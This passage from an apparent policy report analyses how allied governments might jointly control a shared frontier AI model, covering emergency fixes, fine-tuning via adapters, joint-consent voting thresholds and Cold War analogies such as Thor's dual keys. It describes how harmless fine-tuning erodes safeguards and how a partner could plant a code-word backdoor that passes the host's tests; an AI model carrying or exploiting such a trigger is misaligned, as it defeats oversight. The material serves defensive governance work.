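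As with attestation, the members would have to trust the maker of the hardware. Two countries that do not trust each other could each supply a monitoring processor, and the device would lock if the processors gave different outputs. Even then, the processors could not determine a user's purpose, such as whether someone searching for software flaws means to repair or exploit them.

### When a fix cannot wait

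Joint approval is slow, and some faults need fixing within hours. If someone publishes a reliable way around a model's safeguards, or finds a software flaw that would let thieves copy the weights, each day spent testing a fix gives attackers another day to exploit the weakness. Aarne and Petrie note that agreement takes longer with more approvers, and that when everyone must agree, the member least worried about a risk decides whether a new rule against it is adopted.

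The voting threshold strongly affects how quickly governments can approve an urgent fix. Suppose each of five governments has a 90 per cent chance of completing its checks within a day, and their delays are unrelated. All five will be ready in time in about 59 per cent of cases (0.9⁵), and at least three will be ready in more than 99 per cent. Requiring unanimity would therefore leave the flaw open for longer than a day in about two emergencies out of five, while a three-of-five rule would hardly ever do so. Under the three-of-five rule, however, two governments may have to run a change they have not finished checking.

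Members could reduce the conflict by setting different rules for new weights and emergency fixes. New weights can alter almost anything about a model and are rarely the quickest repair, so full joint testing makes sense for them. Developers can usually handle an emergency by changing a filter or the surrounding software. Members could let them do this immediately, provided the change expires after two weeks unless three governments sign it. The time limit matters because an emergency filter, like the one on Fable 5, can also block harmless requests that a partner needs answered.

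A host could abuse this exception by calling any change an emergency, and hostile software can do its damage in an hour. Machines that run the shared model would therefore need strict limits on what they can send out, and each government would need a copy of every emergency change to examine afterwards.

Sometimes the only quick remedy is to switch the model off. The members could let any one government stop it for 72 hours and require three signatures to keep it off longer. If a shared copy of Fable 5 had been running in an allied data centre under that rule in June, Lutnick's Friday order would have lapsed there on the Monday the G7 summit opened, unless two allies had agreed that the danger was real. The rule could not have restored the model on American servers.

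## Who may fine-tune the model

Several governments can test and sign an update, but their test results may no longer hold once one of them fine-tunes the model. Fine-tuning changes the fingerprint of the weights and can cause unintended changes in behaviour, though partners still have good reasons to want it.

### Why partners want to adapt a model

A model trained mostly on English text may write clumsy Finnish or confuse one country's tax law with another's. Its training data does not include an ally's secret files, and it may misinterpret the abbreviations and equipment names that the ally's soldiers use. Its safeguards can also block legitimate military uses. Refusing to explain how a missile finds its target makes sense when the public asks, but an air-defence unit needs that information.

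American agencies already have models adapted to such work. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers. The company said the models refused less often when handling classified material and were better at languages important to national security. An allied defence ministry might want similar models, but it would have to ask a foreign company for them.

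The host worries that a partner will remove safeguards on purpose, or weaken them by accident while training the model for something harmless.

### How harmless training weakens safeguards

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests only after it has learned most of what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that compares fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. A model that refuses to explain a dangerous procedure may therefore still know it, and later training on another subject can weaken the refusal.

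Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training material is harmless. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes an experiment in which a small Llama 2 chat model's safeguards weakened after researchers trained it to solve grade-school maths problems.

*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) covers three models that process sound, four harmless datasets and two sets of safety tests. Fewer than 10 per cent of attempts to get around the safeguards succeeded before fine-tuning, and as many as 87 per cent did afterwards. The researchers selected the harmless recordings they used, so an ordinary ministry archive would probably do less damage. But the result means a host cannot approve a dataset just because nothing in it is harmful.

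The partner may not notice the damage. *SPQR* (2025), a set of tests for image generators, found that picture quality often held steady or improved after harmless fine-tuning, while harmful behaviour returned. A ministry that checked only whether the model had improved at its intended task would judge the training successful.

Repairing a damaged model is also difficult. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes a model that was damaged by narrow harmful training and then given further, harmless training. In one example, the score for bad behaviour fell from 95 to 55, but the model still gave a judgmental, stereotyped answer. Going back to the original weights is safer than trying to remove the fault with more training.

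These experiments mostly used small models whose weights are public, and the size of the effect varied widely. A frontier model on its developer's servers would also keep its separate filters, which a partner's own copy may lack.

### What allies may change on a fighter

The United States faced a similar problem with the F-35, because its partners wanted to adapt the aircraft but the United States would not release the source code. *Eglin getting two new F-35 labs* (Tortorano, 2015) describes a compromise that the head of the F-35 programme announced in October 2014. Partners would get laboratories in which to prepare their own mission data, the files that crews load before each flight. These files cover enemy radars and missiles, terrain, friendly forces and commercial aircraft. Partners can therefore change the aircraft's information about its surroundings without changing the programs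 that fly it.

They do this work at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. One laboratory serves Britain, Australia and Canada, and another serves Norway and Italy. American staff run a third laboratory for all the other foreign customers. According to Aviation Week's *F-35 Customers Funding U.S.-Based Software Update Labs*, foreign air forces had to pay for these $150 million laboratories even though Americans would fill almost half the posts.

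American staff take part in the checking. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 PSC*, a US Air Force web page about the laboratories, says only US citizens may perform certain functions, to protect American technology. It lists 40 British, 20 Australian and 30 American staff in one laboratory, and 8 Italian, 7 Norwegian and 35 American staff in the other.

Partners do not all have the same freedom. In evidence for the International Relations and Defence Committee's *The UK's future relationship with the US* (2025), Justin Bronk, an air-power analyst at RUSI, said that Britain and Australia could modify and create mission data to a significantly greater extent than other partners, including Italy and Norway. The host of an AI model could likewise give its closest allies wider permission to fine-tune it without giving them the weights.

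Israel has the right to install its own software on its F-35s, but it has done so largely by adding systems to the aircraft without changing the core. The United States at first refused to allow Israeli electronic warfare systems in the built-in suite, so Israel planned a plug-in connection to the main computer, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lockheed Martin F-35 "Adir"*. Israel's state-owned aircraft company also built a command and communications system that runs on top of the central avionics. In Defense News' *Israel Seeks Greater Autonomy for F-35 Fighter Force* (2016), a company manager compared the system to an iPhone app and said it "doesn't change anything in the aircraft itself".

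Israel tests many of its additions to the F-35 at home. In November 2020 it received a specially equipped test jet at Tel Nof air base, where its engineers measure how new weapons affect the aircraft in flight and then set the rules for using them. However, the test squadron's commander said the air force "doesn't have access to everything, and cannot fully intervene" (The War Zone, *Israel's Specially-Built F-35I Test Jet Just Touched Down In-Country*). The next year Israel asked for deeper access to the core avionics, and the F-35 programme office answered that it would meet Israel's needs within American security and release policy (Breaking Defense, *Israel Wants To Put New Equipment Inside The F-35*, 2021).

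Lockheed still writes some of the software that Israel needs for its F-35I jets. In April 2026 it won an $11.4 million contract, paid for by Israel, to build three software packages by March 2030. Chomsky reports in *Lockheed Martin awarded contract to advance software modifications for Israel's F-35I Adir* that about 80 per cent of the work will be done in Fort Worth, Texas. Israel has more freedom than any other partner and tests its own weapons at home, but it still relies on Lockheed for part of the integration.

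Japan wanted more than this for its next fighter. It had depended heavily on the United States to develop its earlier F-2, and in July 2020 its defence minister, Taro Kono, made "freedom of modification" a main issue in choosing partners. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *What the trilateral fighter jet program means for Japan* explains this as the ability to make repairs and updates on Japan's own judgement. *The New Partnership among Italy, Japan and the UK* (Marrone, 2025) says Japan turned down Lockheed's offer of an F-22 and F-35 hybrid because the company would disclose too little of the technology.

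In December 2022 Japan joined Britain and Italy in the Global Combat Air Programme, in which each country has an equal share. Marrone describes freedom of modification as giving each country full sovereignty over the core aircraft, so each could change its own jets at home. National authorities would then have much more to check, and the study already calls Italy's slow certification process a "tremendous obstacle" to the programme.

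Nobody has used this freedom yet, because the first aircraft is not due until 2035. The companies will develop some technologies separately, and Italy is pressing for extensive sharing because it cannot modify technology it does not understand. On 3 July 2026 the programme's governing body signed a contract running to the end of 2027 with Edgewing, the three countries' joint company, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Signing of a Contract between the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) International* (2026).

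Britain, Italy and Japan agreed on the right to modify their aircraft before it existed, and each is paying to develop it. An ally that wanted equal freedom to modify an AI model would probably have to help train it. If the ally asked only after the host had finished the model, its position would be closer to that of Israel, which sought deeper access to the F-35 when it was already in service and was limited by American release policy.

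### Four ways to adapt a model

A partner can adapt a model without training it, and the custodian loses control gradually as the changes go deeper:

| Way of adapting | What the partner changes | What the custodian still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and document retrieval | What the model reads before it answers | The weights, filters and versions |
| Fine-tuning on the custodian's servers | The weights, or a small file added to them | Which data it accepts, the tests, and withdrawal of the changed model |
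| Fine-tuning in a sealed facility on the partner's soil | The same, using data the custodian never sees | Whatever the hardware and the agreed software can enforce |
| Free use of the weights | Anything | Future versions only |

**Instructions and document retrieval.** The partner writes standing instructions and connects the model to a store of documents. When an official asks a question, a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the question. As with F-35 mission data, the partner changes the information but not the system. This suits legal work particularly well, since a ministry can replace a repealed law in minutes, while a fine-tuned model may keep repeating the old one. But retrieval does little for a model that writes the local language badly. The passages also have to reach the machine that runs the model, so the partner can't use secret files if that machine is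 an ordinary foreign server.

When a partner fine-tunes the model on the custodian's servers, the partner sends examples, the custodian trains the model on them, and the partner uses the result over the network. The custodian can reject the data, test the fine-tuned model and keep its filters running. It can also leave the original weights unchanged and store the changes in a small separate file, called an adapter.

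An adapter is small because it describes the changes in compressed form. Suppose one part of the model is a table *W* with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, or 64 million weights. Instead of changing every weight, the custodian trains two narrow tables: *B*, which has 8,000 rows and 16 columns, and *A*, which has 16 rows and 8,000 columns. The adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA.

*B* and *A* together contain 256,000 numbers, 0.4 per cent as many as *W*. Multiplying them produces a table of changes the same size as *W*, but it can express only a limited range of changes. The custodian can give each ally its own adapter and withdraw one without affecting the rest. An adapter made for one version of a model will generally not fit the next, so each major update requires new training and tests. Small adapters can weaken safeguards too. An adapter trained on secret files may reveal parts of them, so it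 needs the same protection as the files.

A partner could fine-tune the model in a data centre in its own country that has no outside connection. The host sends the weights there in encrypted form. Protected hardware is meant to keep the partner from copying them, and the lack of a connection keeps the partner's secrets from the developer. Some of the equipment already exists. Since 2025, Google has offered its Gemini models on machines that can run without any connection to the company, and in November 2025 NATO's communications agency chose Google's disconnected cloud for a training centre. A sealed deployment does not automatically include the right to fine-tune, so the partner has to negotiate for that separately.

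**Free use of the weights.** The partner trains the model as it likes, and the host has to rely on the partner's promise not to make forbidden changes.

Many offices need only retrieval. A host could offer it widely and reserve fine-tuning for cases where the partner can show that documents and instructions were not enough. The host would also have fewer modified models to test.

### Approving a model trained on secret data

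Suppose an allied defence ministry wants a model to summarise intelligence reports on enemy air defences. It has 40,000 secret reports in its own language and has tried retrieval, but the model misreads military abbreviations and refuses about one request in ten. The host has placed a model in a sealed facility in the ally's capital, and the two governments have agreed on a procedure for fine-tuning it.

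The ministry first submits a request that names the model version, the purpose, the kind of data, the users and each refusal it wants removed. The host might allow the model to discuss radar ranges and missile guidance, but not nerve agents. Without that list of refusals, neither side could later tell whether a change in the model was permitted or was damage from the fine-tuning.

The next step is the **data check**. The host is not allowed to read the reports, so ministry staff review them, and a scanning program approved by both governments searches them inside the facility. The program sends out only the number of reports it rejected and a fingerprint of the approved set. It will catch openly harmful material, but *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) warns that samples that contain nothing harmful but still weaken a model's safety can usually evade such filters.

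The machine accepts only training data with the approved fingerprint, so nobody can swap the files after the scan. It runs an agreed program and saves the changes as an adapter. The original weights stay unchanged, so the ministry can go back to them.

Both governments then run tests. The ministry has analysts compare the new and old summaries of 500 reports that it kept out of the training. The host sends both the original and the changed version 1,000 requests that the model should refuse. If the original wrongly answers 20 of them, chance alone would typically move that figure by four or five on another set of similar requests. If the changed version answers 40, something has almost certainly gone wrong. The host should repeat the tests with differently worded requests, because *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found that safety results become less consistent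 after fine-tuning.

If the model passes, the ministry releases it to perhaps fifty analysts for three months. During that time, the analysts can report mistakes, the old version remains available, and the model has no access to weapons or outside networks.

**Logging** is harder to agree on, since a full record of the analysts' questions would show the host what the ally was watching and when. Some F-35 partners similarly worried that data from the aircraft's logistics system would show the US military and Lockheed when and where their jets were flying, according to Defense News' *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't* (2019). The ministry could keep the full logs in the facility and send the host only weekly totals of requests and blocked answers. After a serious incident, inspectors from both governments could read the relevant entries together.

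The permission expires after a set period, say six months from release. The machine then stops loading the adapter unless both governments have renewed the permission. They also have to repeat the tests if the developer replaces the underlying model.

### What the host still cannot check

This procedure would catch accidental damage much more reliably than deliberate cheating. Because the partner does some of the training, it could plant a hidden trigger. For example, the ministry could include examples that teach the model to drop its remaining refusals when a request contains a secret code word. The host's 1,000 requests would not contain that word, so the changed model could pass every test.

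The host could search the training data for such examples if it were allowed to read the data. The scanning program is a poor substitute because a code word in a secret report may look like the name of an operation. The ministry could also train a model in good faith to summarise reports on air defences, then use it to choose targets for an attack that the host opposes. The questions put to the model might look much the same for both uses, and the weekly totals would show nothing unusual.

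A few inspectors with permission to see the data would help more than another automatic check. The laboratories in Florida work partly this way, with American staff beside British, Australian, Norwegian and Italian ones. For a sealed AI facility in an allied capital, the host would be asking to send its own people into the partner's building. The partner might accept two named inspectors who could read all the data but not remove any. It might refuse for its most secret sources, and the host would then have to accept the risk or allow only retrieval, without fine-tuning.

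Retrieval leaves the weights as the host tested them, although it doesn't remove the problem of hidden purposes. When nobody from the host may see the data, keeping the weights unchanged is a good reason to prefer retrieval, even if fine-tuning would give better summaries.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

A host would have less to fear from fine-tuning if the model had never learned the most dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by removing text related to biological threats before training a model. They tried two versions of the filter, both of which searched each document for words on a list. The stricter version deleted every document that contained at least two of them, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training set. In the other, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less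 than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered text and one on all the text. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about biological threats and about as well on other subjects. The researchers had to choose the questions carefully, because picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original four-choice test, where random guessing would score 25.

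The filtered models still resisted relearning the removed material when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of related biology text, in up to 10,000 steps. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Harmless training on Wikipedia articles also failed to bring the missing knowledge back, but it quickly undid a leading method that suppresses knowledge after a model has learned it. The Wikipedia result may be more useful to a host worried about accidents in an allied ministry.

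The protection is weaker if the user supplies the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding the suppression method made the models worse at using such text, but none of the combinations withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together, and an allied ministry with a sealed facility would be able to use both.

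A state that wanted to misuse the model could also train it for longer than the researchers did. Their attack took about seventeen hours on two chips, and a government has far more computing power, as well as its own biologists and libraries. Filtering would therefore do more to stop a thief or a careless office than a determined ally. The experiments also measured factual knowledge in small models, and a frontier model might use its knowledge of general biology to work out some of the missing information.

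Filtering suits some dangers better than others. Most ministries do not need detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more infectious, but a cyber agency does need to know about software flaws, because finding and repairing them takes much the same skills as exploiting them. A developer also has to filter before the main training begins, so a partner cannot ask for it as a condition of adapting an existing model.

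A model can use knowledge from documents it is given even if its weights lack that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest that a developer could keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights and put it in a separate database for trusted users. An allied laboratory that develops vaccines could consult the database while other ministries fine-tuned the same model without it. The host could end the laboratory's access to the database without withdrawing the model from the rest of the government, but this would fail if the laboratory had already copied the documents.

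## Who must consent to use: two keys and voting thresholds

A government that runs a shared model in its own building can use it in ways its allies would never have agreed to, even if it leaves the weights untouched. Allies could guard against this by requiring more than one government to consent to certain uses. Britain and the United States had such a rule for the Thor nuclear missiles, up to sixty of which the Royal Air Force (RAF) operated in eastern England until 1963.

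### Two keys for one missile

Under the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes between the Government of the United Kingdom* (1958), Britain provided the sites and crews, and took ownership of the missiles once it could operate them. The nuclear warheads stayed in "full United States ownership, custody and control", as American law required. A launch needed a joint decision by the two governments. After five years, either government could end the agreement with six months' notice.

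The Americans had wanted their own airmen to run the first squadron if British training was late. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) reports that Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wrote to President Eisenhower in the week before the signing to have this provision removed. Under the final text, only British crews would operate the missiles.

A launch would have gone like this:

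1. The President and the Prime Minister agree to launch.
2. Each government sends a coded order down its own line. The British order goes from the Air Ministry through RAF Bomber Command to the squadron. The American order goes from Strategic Air Command, which ran the US nuclear bombers, through its headquarters in Britain.
3. The RAF crew checks the target data, rolls back the missile's shelter, raises the missile and fuels it.
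4. An RAF launch control officer and an American authentication officer check that the orders are genuine.
5. Both officers turn their keys. The British key controls the launch, and the American key arms the warhead.

The launch sequence took fifteen minutes, and the crew could pause it with eight or two minutes to go. The RAF could carry out every step alone except the last. The Americans could refuse to arm the warhead but could not fire the missile without a British crew. Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom* quotes Macmillan telling Parliament in 1957 that the Americans would have "negative control".

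At first the allies planned to store the warheads away from the missiles. Fitting them in a crisis would have taken 57 hours if they were kept in a single American store, or 24 hours if they were kept at the main Thor bases. British intelligence expected at most 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so in May 1960 the allies decided to keep the warheads on the missiles. That made it hard to say what American custody meant. Christian Herter, the US Secretary of State, was warned that if holding one of two firing keys counted as exclusive custody, the British could claim exclusive custody too.

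The keys were also too easy to bypass. In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers had to correct the fault in all the missiles. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways to defeat the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently to expose weaknesses.

Britain and the United States each had one key, but Britain had the stronger veto because its crews operated the missiles. Twigge and Scott think it "perhaps not impossible" that the British crews could have armed the missiles without American permission. They find it almost inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden a British refusal, because only one American took part in each launch. A government whose staff run the data centre would have the same advantage over allies who only hold a key to the model.

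The dual key was required to launch the Thor missiles, but not to prepare them for launch. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Air Marshal Kenneth Cross, the head of Bomber Command, put 59 of the 60 missiles at fifteen minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the Americans. British rules allowed this, and the American officers at the sites would have noticed. But Washington was then treating the readiness of Soviet missiles in Cuba as a sign that Moscow meant to fire them. Moscow could have drawn the same conclusion about the Thors, and the two allies had not jointly decided to take that risk.

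### A promise to consult

American nuclear bombers were also based at British airfields. Britain had no key to them, but it had a promise that their use in an emergency would be a joint decision. In June 1958, the US and UK Governments' *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* settled the procedure for both the bombers and the Thors, under which the two leaders would speak to each other personally. Later prime ministers and presidents updated and reaffirmed it, according to *A matter of joint decision*, a history of the agreement.

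If a President had ignored the promise, a Thor would still have stayed on its pad until a British crew launched it. The bombers had American crews, so Britain could have done little in the time available except protest. The United States also kept the right to move its bombers to bases outside Britain, where the procedure did not apply. The host of an AI model could similarly move sensitive work to a data centre that the agreement does not cover.

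Britain had an even weaker assurance about American action over Cuba. Kennedy told Macmillan only that he would telephone before doing anything drastic, although the US Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, had promised to consult Britain, France and West Germany before any decision. Harold Caccia, the senior official at the Foreign Office, knew Washington well and expected only the weaker assurance to hold. He warned that Kennedy's promise "does not mean that we shall be consulted". He expected Kennedy to have decided before calling, and thought that asking for more time would only suggest that Britain wanted to "chicken out".

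A promise to consult is still worth having, because it gives officials a procedure to rehearse and a government that breaks it has to explain itself afterwards. The promise should also name who decides. Duncan Sandys, the Defence Minister, told MPs that a Thor launch would need a positive decision by both governments, and stressed that this meant governments and not military commanders (Hansard, 1958). Without such a rule, an AI agreement might allow two intelligence agencies that both wanted an operation to approve it without telling their ministers.

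### NATO's weapons and the coded lock

The United States had looser control over shared weapons in other NATO countries. Under nuclear sharing, it kept nuclear weapons in allied countries, and the allies' aircraft and missile units would deliver them in a war. American law required US custody until then.

In late 1960 members of Congress visited more than fifteen nuclear sites in eight countries to see how this worked. Their subcommittee of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) warned Kennedy about accidental detonation and unauthorised use under what it called a "fictional" custody system. According to the 1965 newspaper report *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads*, the American commander in Paris relied on commercial telephone lines to control warheads in Italy and elsewhere.

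Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist who travelled with the group, later described German fighter-bombers that already had nuclear weapons on board. In his account, which Gizmodo reprints from the National Security Archive, the German pilots had virtual control of the weapons. The United States kept physical custody at the base through a young American soldier on guard, and Agnew asked him what he would do if the pilots came running out to their aircraft.

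The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had asked Agnew and another consultant, John Foster, to look into a "permissive link", a lock that would keep a weapon from working until somebody entered a code. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, says the locks were originally meant to prevent use by allies, though they also guard against enemies, terrorists and rogue American troops.

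Kennedy ordered the locks on 6 June 1962 in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962). He chose the widest of five options set out by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. It covered every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, whether in American or allied hands, at a cost of about $23 million. Wiesner expected engineers to finish the work in August 1964. The Thor missiles left service before then and never received the locks.

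Wiesner distinguished four things a lock might do, in order of difficulty. It could stop a single deranged person, satisfy the legal requirement of American control, prevent troops from using a weapon without orders in a crisis or battle, or keep a weapon unusable after a foreign power seized it. Wiesner thought the available locks would probably stop a deranged person and would deter unauthorised use by troops. They could not guarantee the last aim unless the weapon destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, because a state with time and engineers might succeed.

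The protection also depended on who knew the code. Commanders could keep it at a distant headquarters, but then the weapon was useless if communications failed. Giving it to the American officer beside the weapon restored the old speed and much of the old risk. Wiesner reassured Kennedy that the government could release the codes to those officers in an emergency. Allies that share the keys to an AI model would also be tempted to trade security for speed. If five governments each posted an official with a key to the same data centre, approvals would be quick, but the operator would only need to persuade or overpower three people in one building.

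Coded locks strengthened the American veto but gave the allies nothing in return. An allied government could order its own pilots not to fly, but it had no key to the weapons that American units held on its soil. A host state could likewise describe a lock on an exported model as joint control even though only the host can open it.

### Which uses of a model need joint consent

A missile launch is rare and everyone involved knows what it is, whereas a model may answer a million requests a day for a single government. An ally that spent one minute reading each request would need about 2,100 people working eight-hour shifts every day. With five members, each government would have to read the requests of the other four.

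The reviewers would also struggle to tell what a request was for. Someone planning an attack on a power company could ask the model to summarise an equipment manual, then explain an error message, and later write a program that tests passwords. Thousands of maintenance engineers ask for the same things. It makes more sense to require consent for the operation than for each request within it.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to control running models, supports a similar division of labour. It finds that cryptographic signatures suit agreements between states, once the states agree whose signatures to trust. But it rates confining the model to a closed environment and writing the rules of use into software as irrelevant to a treaty. Both methods work inside a particular installation, and national authorities would have to run them.

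Four acts are large enough for several governments to consider one at a time:

| Act | How the members could enforce consent | What one government could still do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting the weights to a new site | Key shares for the encrypted file | Send a readable copy, if it has one |
| Removing safeguards | Machines that load only jointly signed versions | Fine-tune a readable copy |
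| An offensive cyber operation | A signed permit with a target, a model version and an end date | Use another model, or disguise the work as defence |
| Training a successor | Approval before the chips start, and inspectors in the data centre | Train on chips outside the agreement |

**Exporting weights** needs the strictest rule because nobody can undo an export. Members will have good reasons to request one. Belfield notes that running a model in several member states could be faster and more efficient than serving them all from one place. Members voting on an export should assess both the security of the new site and the trustworthiness of the government requesting the weights.

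Members can more easily undo the removal of safeguards if the model stays on a machine they control. They could sign a version with fewer refusals for a named team and let the signature expire after three months. They would then vote on one team's work instead of on whether an ally deserves an unguarded model in general.

Secrecy makes shared consent difficult for an offensive cyber operation. A government that has found a way into a foreign network will not want to tell four others, one of which might warn the target. With two keys, only one ally would have to approve the operation beforehand, and the rest would learn of it later. The permit should also cover the preparations. If it were needed only for the final attack, a member could break into the network and leave its tools there without asking anyone, much as Cross could ready the Thors without an American key.

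Training a successor is the easiest of the four to notice, because it occupies many chips for a long time. The members would need one vote before training and another before anyone uses the result, because nobody knows in advance exactly what the new model will be able to do. The state hosting the chips could still start training without permission unless the chips themselves required the members' signatures.

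A fixed list of acts that need consent will go out of date as models improve. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that developers' safety frameworks set out what the developer must do as capabilities rise, but include little about who may obtain those capabilities. It proposes using the same tests and thresholds to decide on access. Allies could also use them to decide when consent is needed. For example, if a new model passed an agreed level of skill at cyberattacks, the allies would have to vote before any more agencies could use it.

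For everyday requests, the members can agree on rules in advance, keep logs and check them later. Suppose a government sends a million requests a day, of which 200 break the rules, and auditors read a random 1,000. If they recognise every forbidden request they read, they have an 18 per cent chance of catching at least one on any given day, and a 99.8 per cent chance over thirty days. But they would almost certainly miss a single forbidden request, and they would find any violation only after the harm was done.

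The audited government must not be able to edit the logs. At the end of each day, its machine could send the other members a cryptographic fingerprint of the day's log, which would expose any later deletion without revealing the contents. The fingerprint would not expose requests that the machine never logged, so the other members would also have to trust or inspect the logging software.

### How many governments should agree

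A higher voting threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more legitimate ones. In a hypothetical alliance, five states vote independently on each request. Each state has a 10% chance of approving a harmful request and a 10% chance of refusing a legitimate one.

If *n* states vote, *k* approvals are required and each state errs with probability *p*, a harmful request passes with probability

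P = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, added up from j = k to j = n.

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* states out of *n*. With three approvals required, the request passes if three, four or five states err. There are ten ways to choose three states, so the probability that exactly three err is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081. Four errors add 0.00045 and five add 0.00001, for a total of 0.00856, or 0.86 per cent.

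| Approvals required | Harmful requests that pass | Proper requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The right threshold depends on how bad it is to block a proper request compared with approving a harmful one. If nine requests in ten are proper, moving from three approvals to four would block 81 more proper requests for every extra harmful one it stopped. That may be acceptable for exports of weights, where one mistake could put the model permanently in the wrong hands, but it would be too strict for a hospital regulator that needs a few of the model's refusals removed for a month.

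By the same arithmetic, if two states each hold a key, 1 per cent of harmful requests get through and 19 per cent of proper ones are blocked. Requiring three approvals out of five stops slightly more harmful requests and blocks far fewer proper ones. Two keys made sense for Thor because the allies hoped never to launch, so a strong bias towards refusal suited them in peacetime.

The calculation flatters joint control in two ways. First, allies do not judge independently. Smaller members may lack their own testers and rely on the largest member's intelligence. If all five copy one state's judgement in 20 per cent of cases, the error rate with three approvals becomes

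0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.00856 = 0.027,

or 2.7 per cent, about three times as high. Requiring all five approvals would reduce the harmful requests that pass only to 2.0 per cent, because five copied votes amount to one opinion.

The calculation also assumes that every wrong approval is an honest mistake. A government that wants to misuse the model will vote for its own request, so it needs only two of the other four to approve by mistake, which has a 5.2 per cent chance of happening. If that government holds one of two keys, only the other key holder can block the request, and a harmful request passes 10 per cent of the time. The members could bar a government from voting on its own request. If three of the remaining four had to approve, 0.37 per cent of harmful requests would pass and 5.2 per cent of proper ones would fail.

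### Weighted votes and abstentions

The host will probably not accept one vote in five, because it supplies the model and the others could outvote it on how its own technology is used. Aarne and Petrie raise this problem for votes on the rules built into AI chips. They suggest that states could have different numbers of votes, and that a large multinational company might negotiate a vote too. But a majority could write rules that slow down one state's chips or models, or that force a leading state to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on enough votes to block a decision alone.

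A small change in the voting threshold can give the host a veto that the agreement doesn't mention. Suppose the host has three votes and four partners have one each. If a request needs four votes, the partners can approve it together against the host's wishes. If it needs five, they can't approve it without the host.

If every government has the same 10 per cent error rate, the five-vote rule would let through 0.52 per cent of harmful requests and block 10.3 per cent of proper ones. Compared with three equal votes out of five, it stops a few more harmful requests but blocks twelve times as many proper ones, because a mistake by the host alone can block a request. A partner should compare the loss of those proper requests with what it would get if the host refused to share at all. It could also ask to limit the host's veto to exports of weights and successor models, where the host has most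 to lose.

Voting rules must also cover abstentions. A government may abstain because it has no staff to check the request, or because it does not want its opinion recorded. If a request needs three approvals however many governments vote, each abstention works as a refusal. With two governments abstaining, the other three must all agree, and they will block 27 per cent of proper requests. If a request needs only a majority of those voting, two approvals are enough, and 2.8 per cent of harmful requests will pass. Two friendly governments could then help a third by abstaining. For irreversible acts, it is safer to require a fixed number of approvals, so that an abstention counts as a refusal.

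### When there is no time to vote

The allies' 1958 plans allowed urgent action before a joint decision only if it could be reversed. If radar showed a Soviet attack on its way, the head of Strategic Air Command could send bombers towards their targets before the President and the Prime Minister had spoken, but the bombers would not pass a set line without a further order. Thor missiles could not turn back after launch, so they had to stay on the ground until the joint decision.

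A similar rule could work for AI. If attackers were inside an ally's hospital network, the ally could immediately use a version of the model with fewer safeguards, but only on its own networks and under a temporary permission like the one for emergency fixes. The ally would still need consent before striking back at the attackers' computers, because the damage might be permanent and it might have identified the wrong attacker. An emergency should not justify exporting weights, because the ally can use the model over a network or use a copy already in place.

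The other members may not answer in time. Cross, who had nuclear weapons at fifteen minutes' readiness during the Cuban crisis, recalled that there was no one at the other end of the telephone at either the Air Ministry or Strategic Air Command. His senior air staff officer remembered continuous contact with both, and the records show that an instruction reached Cross on 27 October. Each member of an AI agreement would still need at least two deputies who could vote at any hour, over lines that did not depend on the network under attack.

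## Why partners cheat, leave or build their own

A government that loses a vote on a shared model can accept the result or break the arrangement to get what it wanted. It might misuse the model in secret, take a copy of the weights, or leave.

A partner that secretly misuses the model stays a member and keeps receiving new versions, so it has to keep hiding the misuse. Logs and inspections give the other members a chance to catch it each month. A partner that copies the weights has to succeed only once, and nobody can undo the theft. It might run the copy at once or store it in case the host cuts off its access, and outsiders could not tell which. Partners usually leave openly, and leaving may be lawful, as it was under the Thor agreement. But a partner that leaves takes its money and testers with it, and the other members have no say over what it builds next.

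### Britain and the bomb, 1943 to 1958

In August 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the secret *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which gave an economic reason for putting a joint project in one country. Building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would have wasted scarce wartime resources, so the plants went to the United States, which paid most of the cost. The two leaders promised never to use the atomic bomb against each other, and to use it against anyone else only if both agreed. The agreement, reprinted by the International Churchill Society (2023), also let the President decide what share of any post-war commercial benefits Britain would get.

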